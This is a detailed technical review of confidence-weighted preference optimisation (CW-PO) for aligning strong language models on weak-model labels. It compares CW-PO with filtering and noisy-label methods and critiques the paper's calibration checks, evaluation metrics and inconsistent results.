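If the weak model's probabilities are accurate, noise reduction gives no reason to prefer C to a filter, and the strictest filter is by far the best. If the weak model is overconfident, the strictest filter is the worst choice, even below equal weights. C does reasonably well in both cases. The main theoretical reason to use weighting is therefore that it is safer when nobody knows how far to trust the largest margins.

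### The experiment that motivated CW-PO

Afzali and colleagues first tried filtering the weakly labelled pairs in HH-RLHF. They ranked the pairs by margin and trained strong models on the top 30%, 50% or 75%, or on all of them. The table gives GRA in per cent, averaged over the harmlessness data, the helpfulness data and the two combined.

| Training pairs | OPT-125M to OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B |
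|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Top 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Top 75% | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| All weak labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |

Training on the 30% of weak labels with the highest confidence beat training on all of them by 3.3 points with the OPT models and 6.1 points with the Qwen models. It also beat training on human labels for more than three times as many pairs. These results led Afzali and colleagues to build the weak model's confidence into the loss.

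The pattern doesn't fit the noise argument very well, though. The least confident quarter of the pairs should have the least reliable labels, yet dropping it raised GRA by only 0.6 and 0.2 points. Going from the top 50% to the top 30% added 2.2 and 2.9 points, even though the pairs removed had larger margins than half of the dataset. Much of the gain probably comes from something other than removing wrong labels, such as a wider gap in quality between the two answers.

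Shorter training is another possible explanation. Five passes through 30% of the pairs take about 1,160 steps, compared with 3,900 for the whole set, so the filtered runs had much less time to overfit. Training on a random 30% of the pairs would separate the effect of confidence from the effect of a shorter run, but Afzali and colleagues report no such control. It matters because Qi and colleagues found that training on a random tenth of a preference dataset can nearly match or beat training on all of it.

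### The direct comparison

Afzali and colleagues then compared CW-DPO with filters that keep the top 30% and the top 40%:

| Models and data | Top 30% | Top 40% | CW-DPO | Lead over top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, harmless | 72.3 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 0.6 |
| OPT, helpful | 70.1 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 2.6 |
| OPT, both | 67.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, harmless | 70.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, helpful | 58.7 | 60.2 | 70.8 | 12.1 |
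| Qwen, both | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.2 | 3.9 |
| Average | 68.5 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 3.8 |

CW-DPO beat each filter in all six comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, it would beat a given filter all six times about once in 64 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because "both" combines the other two datasets, but the consistent wins are still some evidence for weighting.

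The size of weighting's lead over the top-30% filter is less certain. More than half of the total gain comes from the Qwen models on the helpfulness data, and without those results the average lead is 2.1 points. Each figure also comes from a single run.

There is also reason to doubt that the models were trained under the same conditions for both methods. The filters' scores come from the selection experiment, in which equal weights on all the weak labels gave the Qwen models an average of 60.8%. In the comparison of weighting functions, the weight σ(m) gave the same models 69.4%, although σ(m) barely differs from equal weights (in the five-pair example, its effective sample size is 4.8 out of 5). On the helpfulness data the gap is wider, at 67.8% for σ(m) against 52.3% for equal weights.

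Such a small change in the weights can hardly add 15 points. A difference in training or evaluation between the two sets of runs seems a more likely cause, especially since their human-label baselines also conflict. If so, that difference could account for some or all of the filters' deficit. The table still supports the claim that weighting is no worse than a good filter.

### The practical trade

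Afzali and colleagues' main objection to filtering is that nobody knows the right threshold in advance. They report that the best threshold varies between datasets, and judging by their figures, it may also vary between models. On the combined data, for example, the top 40% worked better for the OPT models and the top 30% for the Qwen models. These differences are only 0.5 and 0.9 points, so they could be chance. With OPT on the helpfulness data, the two thresholds differ by 4 points, which is less likely to be chance.

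When many pairs have similar score gaps, a small change in a gap-size threshold can add or remove many of them. Keeping a fixed share of pairs, ranked by gap, avoids this problem but assumes that every dataset has the same share of usable pairs.

The usual way to choose a threshold is to try several, which uses up the computation that filtering saves. Training on the top 30% of pairs takes 30% as much computation as training on all of them. Trying 30%, 50%, 75% and 100% takes 2.55 times as much as one full run, and comparing the results requires a trusted measure of quality. CW-DPO requires only one run, but that run processes every pair, including those with weights so close to zero that they hardly affect the strong model. The weak model scores all the pairs in either case, but this takes little computation compared with training a model of 7 or 14 billion parameters.

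A filter that keeps a fixed share of the pairs has an advantage over C. It depends only on the ranking of the margins, so multiplying all the weak model's scores by 3 doesn't change which pairs it keeps. The same multiplication can make CW-DPO nearly the same as ordinary DPO. The influence of weights also fades as training continues, while a filter's effect does not.

Filtering can reduce the variety of the training data. If the weak model has small margins on every pair about tax law, a strict filter removes the topic from preference training, while C keeps it at low weight. Researchers still pursue filtering, however. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, argue that ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO's gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned, and their method leaves out the most ambiguous ones.

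Weighting and filtering could easily be combined, though Afzali and colleagues did not test this. If the weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 30% of pairs with the lowest weights would hold only 9% of the total weight. Dropping those pairs and weighting the rest by C would cut training compute by almost a third and change the updates little. The threshold would also matter less than with filtering alone, because the pairs near it would have small weights.

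Neither method protects against a confident mistake. Suppose the label on the pair with a margin of 5 in the five-pair example is wrong. With equal weights, this pair has 20% of the influence. C raises its share to 39%, and the top-40% filter raises it to 50%.

### Getting a second opinion on each label

A small margin shows at most that the weak model was uncertain about a label. The margin can't show that the label is wrong, because both come from the same scores and so always agree. Detecting a wrong label requires a second judgement that can differ from the label. Several methods get one from another model, or from the strong model during training, and then drop, flip or down-weight the suspect pairs. These methods were designed for noisy human labels but could also work on a weak model's labels.

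In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) filter pairs using collaborative reward modelling, which trains two reward models side by side. At the start of each pass through the data, the method sorts the pairs from large margins to small. In each batch, both models compute their loss on every pair. Each model then selects the pairs with the lowest losses, usually 70% or 80% of the batch, and the other model trains only on those. The exchange is meant to prevent confirmation bias, in which a model that selects its own training data tends to keep the pairs that agree with its existing errors.

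Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, with the original labels and with a random 40% of them flipped. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known better answers, gave these accuracies:

| Training method | Original labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all pairs | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| One model, filtering by its own loss | 71.2% | 67.6% |
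| One model, pairs sorted, no filtering | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Two models, filtering for each other, unsorted | 75.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, filtering for each other, sorted | 77.6% | 74.4% |

The full method gained 10 points with flipped labels, but sorting alone accounts for about 7 of them, so most of the gain does not come from finding wrong labels. The improvement was also larger with the original labels than with the flipped ones. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, the full method reached only 61.1% after the flips, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. Using a second model instead of self-selection has a clearer benefit of almost 7 points with flipped labels, although sorting may explain part of that too.

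This method also needs a threshold. With 20% of the labels flipped, dropping 10% to 30% of each batch gave 76% to 77% accuracy, but dropping 40% gave 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the data to estimate how many labels are wrong. Their approach takes more computation than training one small model. However, two collaborating Qwen models with 3 billion parameters each reached 77.2% on RewardBench, while a single 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.0% with about 10% less computation.

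*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses the model being trained to check the labels. Its loss, Hölder-DPO, is designed so that a pair's influence fades if the model favours the rejected response strongly enough, and the pairs that lose their influence are the likely mistakes. The method found substantial noise in HH-RLHF, and removing the suspect pairs also improved the results of other training methods.

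### Discounting labels that the strong model contradicts

RE-PO keeps every pair and estimates the probability that its label is right. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine two pieces of evidence: the strong model's own current preference, σ(h), and the annotator's reliability a, the share of that annotator's labels that are right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is right is

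q = σ(h)·a / [ σ(h)·a + (1 − σ(h))·(1 − a) ]

With DPO, the loss is the conservative DPO loss with q as the soft label, a weighted average of the losses for the given label and its reversal. After each update, the estimate of the annotator's reliability moves towards the average q of that annotator's labels. The procedure is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that here alternates between estimating which labels are right and training on those estimates. Cao and colleagues added it to DPO, IPO and two related losses, and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 generally improved, by up to 7.0 points.

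RE-PO describes its loss as reversing the direction of training when a label is wrong, but with DPO the loss discounts suspect labels without flipping them. The push on h is q − σ(h), and q is always larger than σ(h) if the annotator is right more than half the time. Because the algorithm recalculates q at every step, a pair then never pushes the strong model away from the pair's label. If the strong model firmly disagrees with the label, the push just becomes very weak.

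In its original form, RE-PO would treat a weak model as one annotator with a single reliability for all its labels. CW-PO has more detailed information, because the weak model gives each label its own probability, σ(m). Using σ(m) in place of a simplifies the formula to

q = σ(h + m)

so the two models' margins simply add up. The table compares the resulting push with those of DPO and CW-DPO for a pair with a margin of 2. Negative values of h mean that the strong model prefers the other answer.

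| Method | h = 2 | h = 0 | h = −2 | h = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| CW-DPO | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| RE-PO with a = σ(m) | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

CW-DPO and this version of RE-PO initially apply the same gradient to a pair, because at that point it depends only on the weak model's scores. As the strong model comes to disagree with the label, CW-DPO increases the gradient and RE-PO reduces it. Adding RE-PO's adjustment to CW-PO would take little extra computation, since training already computes h. It would help only if the strong model learned enough from the other pairs to recognise a wrong label. If the weak model makes the same mistake throughout the dataset, the strong model will probably learn it and agree with the wrong labels.

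*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from suspect pairs in two ways. First, it pulls unusually high losses in towards the rest, so that those pairs can't dominate a batch but still have some effect. The DPO loss is 0.69 at h = 0 and 5.0 at h = −5, so a few firmly contradicted labels can make up much of a batch's total. This step is a softened form of winsorizing, a statistical technique for handling extreme values, and the method first appeared as winsorized DPO. Second, it mixes the reversed label into the loss for a limited number of pairs that conflict with the preference the model is developing. This starts only after a warm-up period, because the model's margins mean little at first.

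In experiments with four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, CompassDPO consistently outperformed DPO and several of its variants, especially after Liu and colleagues flipped some labels. A high loss can mean that a label is wrong or that a pair is hard, and the softened limit is a compromise between treating the pair as mislabelled and treating it as hard.

### How well any method can find wrong labels

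Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a limit that applies to all these methods. Suppose that someone knows the true score gap d between two answers, sees one label, and has to decide whether it was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The probability of a flipped label is 45% for a gap of 0.2, 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps on the order of log n, which is 10.8 for 49,500 pairs. No method can therefore find the wrong labels on close pairs from a single label per pair. Giving these pairs little weight, as CW-PO does, is well justified because it is about the best option available. Methods that look for wrong labels can help only on pairs with a clear winner.

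Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu's own method, RW-DPO, estimates a separate reliability for each pair. The reliability stays at exactly 1 unless the strong model clearly contradicts the label, in which case it can fall as low as 0, which reverses the label. Because the strong model's margins grow during training, a fixed cut-off would mark more and more pairs as suspect, so RW-DPO divides the margins by a measure of their spread. CW-PO doesn't have this problem because the weak model's scores stay fixed during training.

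They tested it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. A reward model compared the trained models' responses with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. Robust DPO had the advantage of being given the true flip rate.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
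| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO performed very well despite the flipped labels, although it marked only about 30% of them as suspect, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, mixes every label with its reversal according to the strong model's margin. Its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it performed just as well as RW-DPO. For this kind of noise, softening the training signal in the right way seems to matter more than identifying which labels are wrong.

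But random flips are a harsher test than a weak model's mistakes. They reverse labels on clear pairs as often as on close ones, and Tao and Li found them far more harmful than the same number of disagreements between OPT-125M and the crowd workers. A method that gains 20 points over DPO when 30% of the labels are flipped at random could gain much less on weak labels, where most of the mistakes are on pairs that C already gives little weight.

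## How well the aligned models score, and how far the tests can be trusted

Afzali and colleagues tested CW-PO on HH-RLHF, TL;DR and UltraFeedback Binarized (UFB). They trained the weak model on a random 30% of each dataset, with the original labels, and trained the strong model on the other 70%. They compared three versions of the strong model, all trained on the same pairs:

- The "human" version used the dataset's own labels and counted every pair equally. For UFB those labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so the name is misleading there.
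- WS-DPO used labels from a weak model trained with Tao and Li's recipe, and also counted every pair equally.
- CW-DPO used labels from a weak model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and weighted each pair by C.

Each version was first fine-tuned on the answers that its own labels marked as chosen, then went through preference training. The measure is again gold reward accuracy (GRA), on which 50% means that preference training made answers worse as often as better, according to a separate reward model's scores. That reward model was a 2025 model from the Skywork series for HH-RLHF and UFB, and an older one from the OpenAssistant project for TL;DR.

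### Results for the largest models

In the main experiment, OPT-125M labelled pairs for OPT-13B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled pairs for Qwen2.5-14B. Afzali and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and robust DPO in place of DPO. The table gives GRA in per cent, averaged over the three datasets.

| Strong model and loss | Human labels | Weak labels, equal weights | Weak labels, weighted by C |
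|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |
| Average | 65.8 | 65.7 | 69.1 |

CW-PO beats equally weighted weak labels by 3.4 points and human labels by 3.3 points. Afzali and colleagues report these leads as relative gains of 5.2% and 5%. The lead is fairly consistent across the 18 combinations of model, loss and dataset. CW-PO beat the weak-label baseline in 16 of them and human labels in 17, and its losses were all smaller than one point. The near tie between the two baselines supports Tao and Li's conclusion that weak labels work about as well as human ones.

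Weighting helped least with DPO, where the average lead over the weak-label baseline was 1.6 points, compared with 3.6 for IPO and 5.0 for robust DPO. This is possibly because robust DPO's gradient never falls below a fixed minimum, so even a nearly random label keeps changing the model, and multiplying by C lowers that minimum for pairs with doubtful labels. But one result accounts for almost a quarter of the overall lead. With robust DPO on TL;DR, OPT-13B scored 47.7% with equal weights and 61.4% with CW-PO. Without this result, the overall lead over the weak-label baseline is 2.8 points.

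### Other sizes, model families and judges

The next table shows CW-DPO's lead in GRA points for strong models of different sizes trained with DPO. A negative number means CW-DPO did worse.

| Strong model | HH-RLHF, over WS-DPO | HH-RLHF, over human labels | TL;DR, over WS-DPO | TL;DR, over human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 3.2 | −1.6 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.8 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
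| OPT-6.7B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| OPT-13B | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.5 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In the Qwen family, the method's lead over WS-DPO shrinks from 7 or 8 points in the two smallest models to almost nothing at 14 billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a stronger starting model leaves less room for improvement. That may be true on HH-RLHF, where Qwen2.5-14B scores about 80%, but on TL;DR it scores only 66%, which leaves plenty of room. The trend matters because the method is meant to align models much stronger than the annotator. The trend may be specific to DPO, though, since Qwen2.5-14B still gained about 3 points from weighting with the other two losses.

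The weak and strong models need not come from the same family. In nine comparisons with mixed families, including one set with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the strong model, CW-DPO scored higher than training on human labels every time. Average GRA was 68.2% for CW-DPO, 66.0% for WS-DPO and 65.0% for human labels.

The advantage was smaller on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which Afzali and colleagues added after a reviewer's comment. The questions came from four Reddit forums, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, and the judge was a preference model built for such data. CW-DPO averaged 56.6%, WS-DPO 55.8% and human labels 53.9%. All three are close to 50%, so none of the methods improved the answers much.

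GPT-4 also compared answers in the main experiment. By its judgments, the average win rates were 70.6% for CW-PO, 66.0% for the weak-label baseline and 66.3% for human labels. This is useful support because GPT-4 is a very different kind of judge from a reward model, and it gave CW-PO a slightly larger lead than the reward model did.

It is less clear what GPT-4 compared the answers with. Afzali and colleagues describe the opponent as the model before preference training, but in the prompt they print, the opponent's answer comes from a field called "chosen", the usual name for the dataset's preferred answer. The field may hold the earlier model's answer. If it holds the dataset's answer, the win rates measure something different from GRA, which could explain why OPT-13B's win rate on HH-RLHF was below 50% in seven of nine cases while its GRA was above 55% in all nine. Using the dataset's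 answer would make the comparison between methods fairer, though, because the opponent would be fixed. The prompt also always puts the trained model's answer first, which can shift all the win rates up or down if GPT-4 tends to favour one position.

### The claim that 20% of the labels beats 100%

Afzali and colleagues state in the abstract that CW-PO with 20% of the human annotations outperforms standard DPO with all of them. The evidence is a single comparison on HH-RLHF, with a GRA of 70.3% for CW-DPO and 69.7% for full human labels, a difference of three prompts in a test of 500.

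The 69.7% is also hard to match with the other results. A separate table compares CW-DPO, with 30% of the human labels, against DPO on the complete human-labelled dataset:

| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, CW-DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpful | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF (both) | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
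| TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Average | 66.4 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 70.6 |

Models trained on full human labels score 71.9% or 72.7% on HH-RLHF here, both higher than CW-DPO's 70.3%. The average of OPT-1.3B's harmlessness and helpfulness scores is exactly 69.7%, so the figure in the 20% comparison may be that average, but Afzali and colleagues don't explain how they got the figure.

The claim for 30% of the labels has much better support, because CW-DPO wins seven of the eight comparisons in the table, by 4 points on average. It loses on HH-RLHF with OPT-1.3B, one of the paper's main settings.

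Extra human labels hardly raise GRA, so outperforming a model trained on all the human-labelled pairs is also a modest achievement. When Afzali and colleagues trained the same two strong models on only 70% of those pairs, GRA on HH-RLHF and TL;DR was 0.4 to 2.2 points lower than with all of them. Tao and Li had already found that a weak model trained on one sixteenth of the data produced labels nearly as useful as human ones without any weighting, so much of the reduction in human labelling comes from using a weak annotator rather than from weighting its labels.

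For someone with a fixed labelling budget, the more useful comparison is between training the strong model directly on the human-labelled pairs with DPO and using those pairs to train an annotator for CW-DPO. Afzali and colleagues tried both on HH-RLHF, and CW-DPO did better at every split they tested. This result depends on having many unlabelled pairs, because at a 20% split the annotator labels four times as many pairs as people did. CW-DPO's strong model never trains on the human-labelled pairs. Adding them at full weight would probably improve its results further and would require no new labels.

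### Conflicting scores for the same setting

The paper reports some settings more than once, with very different results. For HH-RLHF with human labels, OPT-1.3B scores 71.5% in the comparison of model sizes and 64.4% in the earlier experiment on selecting confident pairs. Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.1% and 61.8% in the same two experiments. These gaps of about 7 and 9 points are more than twice CW-PO's average lead in the main experiment.

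The two experiments report different scores for training on human labels, and the difference can change the conclusion. With OPT-1.3B, CW-DPO's 69.9% is either 5.5 points above the human-label score or 1.6 points below it, depending on which human-label score is right. With Qwen2.5-7B, CW-DPO wins by either 13.4 or 4.1 points. Afzali and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The experiments may have used different training settings, test prompts or starting models.

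At least one other conflict looks like a copying error. In a comparison of training on fixed and newly generated answers, CW-DPO with Qwen2.5-3B scores 61.3% on HH-RLHF and 56.6% on TL;DR for the fixed data. In the comparison of model sizes, that model scores 73.3% and 62.7%, while OPT-13B has the same scores as Qwen2.5-3B has in the first comparison.

Other researchers could settle such questions by running the code. A footnote in the paper links to a project website for the code, but Afzali and colleagues say there only that an implementation "will be released soon". The paper passed peer review at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but no independent group seems to have published a replication. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO, their own method for weighting preference pairs, with seven other robust versions of DPO, but not with CW-PO. They were studying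 wrong labels in general, so the omission is little evidence about CW-PO's quality, but it means that the evidence still comes from one team.

### How much could be chance

Afzali and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. To check reliability, they divided the main experiment's test prompts into three parts and computed the standard deviation of GRA across them, which was usually between 1 and 5 points. This measures how much the score depends on the choice of prompts, but not how much it would change if they retrained the model with a different random seed.

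The scores themselves suggest how large the tests were. All 18 of Qwen2.5-14B's scores on HH-RLHF and TL;DR in the main experiment are multiples of 0.2, which is what 500 test prompts would produce. At a GRA of 65%, the standard error with 500 prompts is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 points. For the difference between two models it is about 3 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat less if both find the same prompts easy. A lead of 3 points in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence.

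The average over all 18 comparisons is much more reliable than any single comparison. If the comparisons were independent, its standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the 3.4-point lead would be nearly five times that. But they share some sources of error. For example, each weak model labels a dataset only once, and all three losses use those labels, so a model that happened to label well would improve all three results. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though it could easily explain the order of the methods in any one row, or a gap of 0.6 points like the one behind the 20% claim.

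### Better labels or better weights

The larger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. CW-DPO weights the pairs, but it also takes its labels from a more accurate annotator than WS-DPO does, so better labels alone could account for some or all of its lead.

The obvious control is to train on the Bradley–Terry labels with equal weights. Weighting by σ(m) comes close to this, because σ(m) varies little between pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B, weighting by C scored 3.3 points higher on average than weighting by σ(m), which suggests that weighting contributes to the scores.

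The selection experiment points the other way. It includes runs on all the Bradley–Terry labels with equal weights, and on HH-RLHF these scored 65.9% with OPT-1.3B and 63.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. CW-DPO's scores are far higher, but so are the human-label scores reported alongside them. A fairer approach is to compare each method with the human labels from its own set of runs:

| Lead over human labels, HH-RLHF | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
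|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Weighted by C | −1.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Weighting gives no improvement by this measure. The result comes from only two models with one run each, so it is too noisy to show that weighting fails, but the paper's evidence that the weights have a separate effect is clearly weaker than its main table suggests.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) varies the weighting of preferences separately from the evidence behind them, which CW-PO does not do. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using preferences between attempts at a task. The evidence for a preference comes from either the same group of attempts or a different group, and preferences get either weights based on that evidence or equal weights with the same total. Using evidence from the same group raised the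 success rate by about 2.4 points under either kind of weighting. Weighting by evidence raised it by 1.6 to 1.7 points with either kind of evidence.

A similar design for CW-PO would use Tao and Li's labels and the Bradley–Terry labels separately, each with equal weights and with C, which makes four versions. Afzali and colleagues ran only two of these in their main experiment.

The comparison with human labels has the same flaw. CW-DPO weights only the weak labels, so a win for CW-DPO doesn't show that weak labels are better than human ones. Weighting might also improve training on human labels. Luo and colleagues found that RW-DPO with some labels flipped produced better models than ordinary DPO with the original labels, so a change in how the loss treats each pair can matter more than a difference in label quality. Training on human labels with the weak model's weights would show whether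 the same is true here.

### Shuffling the weights

Even with identical labels, a gain over equal weights wouldn't prove that the weak model's confidence is informative. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of training pairs and change the size of individual updates, and either could improve the result by limiting overfitting. Researchers can test for this by randomly shuffling the same weights among the pairs.

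Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, ran this control in a related setting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human-written answers from Reddit and StackExchange, giving more weight to the answers that readers preferred. An answer one standard deviation above the average for its question got about 2.7 times the weight of an average answer. For the control, they trained ten models for each of the four combinations of model and dataset, with the same weights shuffled among the answers to each question.

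A further test measured how strongly each model favoured the preferred answer in new pairs. In all four combinations, the real weights improved this more than any of the ten shuffles did. If it made no difference which pair got which weight, the real weights would beat all ten shuffles once in 11 tries, and would do so in all four combinations less than once in 14,000.

In the control, all 40 models trained with shuffled weights assigned lower probability to new human-written answers than models trained with equal weights did. The real weights lowered this probability by no more than any of the shuffles did. Uneven weighting therefore has this effect regardless of what the weights represent.

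The experiment doesn't validate C, because its weights came from readers' votes and applied to single answers in ordinary fine-tuning. But the same test would be simple to run in CW-PO. Researchers would shuffle C among the 49,500 pairs from HH-RLHF and leave every label unchanged, which preserves the average weight and the effective sample size. If CW-DPO clearly beat the shuffled versions, the weak model's confidence would have to be the reason. If the shuffled versions did equally well and all of them beat equal weights, the benefit would come from uneven weighting in general. A stricter test would shuffle weights only among pairs with similar differences in length, to check whether C mainly measures how much longer one answer is. Ten extra runs would be practical with OPT-1.3B, but would take a lot of compute with a 14-billion-parameter model.

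### What gold reward accuracy measures

GRA measures how much a model improves from its starting point, and the starting points may differ. Each version of the strong model is first fine-tuned on the answers its own labels selected, and Afzali and colleagues apparently compare the model after preference training with that fine-tuned model. Suppose preference training raises model A's typical reward from 2 to 4 and model B's from 4 to 5. Model A will probably have the higher GRA, although model B writes better answers.

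In practice the starting models may be fairly similar. Tao and Li found that the answers people chose in HH-RLHF had an average gold reward of 5.77, compared with 5.63 for the answers their weak model chose. Afzali and colleagues also avoid the problem in one comparison, where they scored answers to the same prompts from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with CW-DPO and one with human labels. The CW-DPO version had the higher reward on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets. This is better evidence than GRA, but they don't compare CW-DPO with WS-DPO in this way.

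Some of the starting models were also easy to beat. One replied that it didn't have the information when asked how to keep a baby's teeth clean, but after CW-DPO training its answer was to use a damp cloth or a soft toothbrush. Another starting model was asked to summarise a Reddit post and produced only the sentence "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content." A high GRA can partly reflect fixing such failures, which many kinds of preference training might do.

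GRA also ignores the size of each change. A model that slightly improves 70% of its answers and makes the other 30% dangerous would score 70%. The average reward would reveal some of that damage, and a count of very low scores would reveal more. Ignoring size matters most for harmlessness, where a few terrible answers can outweigh many small improvements.

The weak annotator and the judge are both reward models that learned from preference comparisons, so they could share a bias, such as one towards long or confident answers. CW-DPO would pass the annotator's bias on to the strong model, and the judge would reward it. One example that Afzali and colleagues give of improved alignment shows how this could happen. A Reddit user asks in 60 words how to rebuild trust in a relationship. Asked to summarise the post, the CW-DPO model writes 62 words addressed to the user, while the starting model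 summarises it accurately in 40. The judge still gave the longer text a high reward of 5.3. GPT-4's agreement with the overall results makes it less likely that shared biases explain CW-PO's whole lead, but language models used as judges can also be biased towards length.

GRA is best understood as evidence that preference training moved a model towards answers that a particular reward model scores highly. Those scores are a reasonable proxy for helpfulness in ordinary chat, but a poor one for honesty or for behaviour in situations unlike the test prompts. GRA also doesn't show that a model has become more like people. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on human-written answers and then applied DPO to pairs of such answers, the models matched human preferences better, but their own answers became less like the ones people write.

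Afzali and colleagues report no test in which people compared the models' answers. Such a test could use a few hundred blind comparisons between CW-DPO, WS-DPO and the model trained on human labels. It would need no starting model or reward model, and far fewer human judgements than the roughly 21,000 used to train the annotator.

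## When the weak model is confidently wrong

CW-PO protects the strong model from a bad label only if the weak model gave that label a small margin. A wrong label with a large margin gets almost full weight. The method therefore needs labels with large margins to be right more often than labels with small ones, by roughly as much as C implies.

Afzali and colleagues call C "well-calibrated" without testing this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step wherever a Bradley–Terry model's confidence matters, because its scores are not probabilities. This is somewhat less of a problem for CW-PO because it uses the gap between two scores, but training fits the resulting probabilities only to the training pairs.

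### Checking the weights against human labels

A weight of C implies that the label is right with probability (1 + C)/2. Researchers can test this by sorting pairs into bands by weight and counting how often the weak label matches the human one in each band.

| Weight C | Agreement with people if C is calibrated |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.9999 | 99.995% |

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and actual agreement, with larger bands counting for more. Suppose three equally large bands have average weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and their labels match the human ones 54%, 65% and 72% of the time. Overall agreement is then about 64%, as for OPT-125M on HH-RLHF, and the ECE is about 11 percentage points. The weights that fit these results are 0.08, 0.30 and 0.44. C would still rank the bands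 correctly, but it would give a pair in the top band nine times the weight of one in the bottom band, instead of the correct five and a half times.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) runs this check on language models that judge other models' answers. It multiplies each judge's score gap by a fitted constant, applies the sigmoid to get a probability, and compares that probability with human agreement in ten bands of equal size. It counts an ECE above 7 points as a breakdown of calibration.

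The same check would take almost no extra work for CW-PO. Afzali and colleagues already have human labels for the 49,500 HH-RLHF pairs that the weak model annotates, which they used to measure overall agreement. Ten bands would contain nearly 5,000 pairs each, enough to measure agreement to within about one percentage point.

### Disagreements with high and low weights

The closest the CW-PO paper comes to such a check is a set of eight pairs on which the weak model and the human annotator disagree. Four have low weights, and they mostly support the method. For example, both answers to "Are you a robot?" reassure the user that the model doesn't hate humans, and the pair's weight is 0.0038. In another pair, both answers are "You're welcome," but the weight is 0.0286 instead of 0, so the printed texts may leave out a small difference.

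The four pairs with high weights are less reassuring:

| Opening request | Answer chosen by the weak model | Answer chosen by the person | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to avoid paying taxes | Download it from a browser | Gives a website and calls it safe | 0.9999 |
| Foods that curb appetite | Salads, whole grains, beans and nuts | Drink water and exercise | 0.9995 |
| Treating red ant stings | Remove the stings and cool the area | Avoid irritating creams, use soap and water | 0.9559 |
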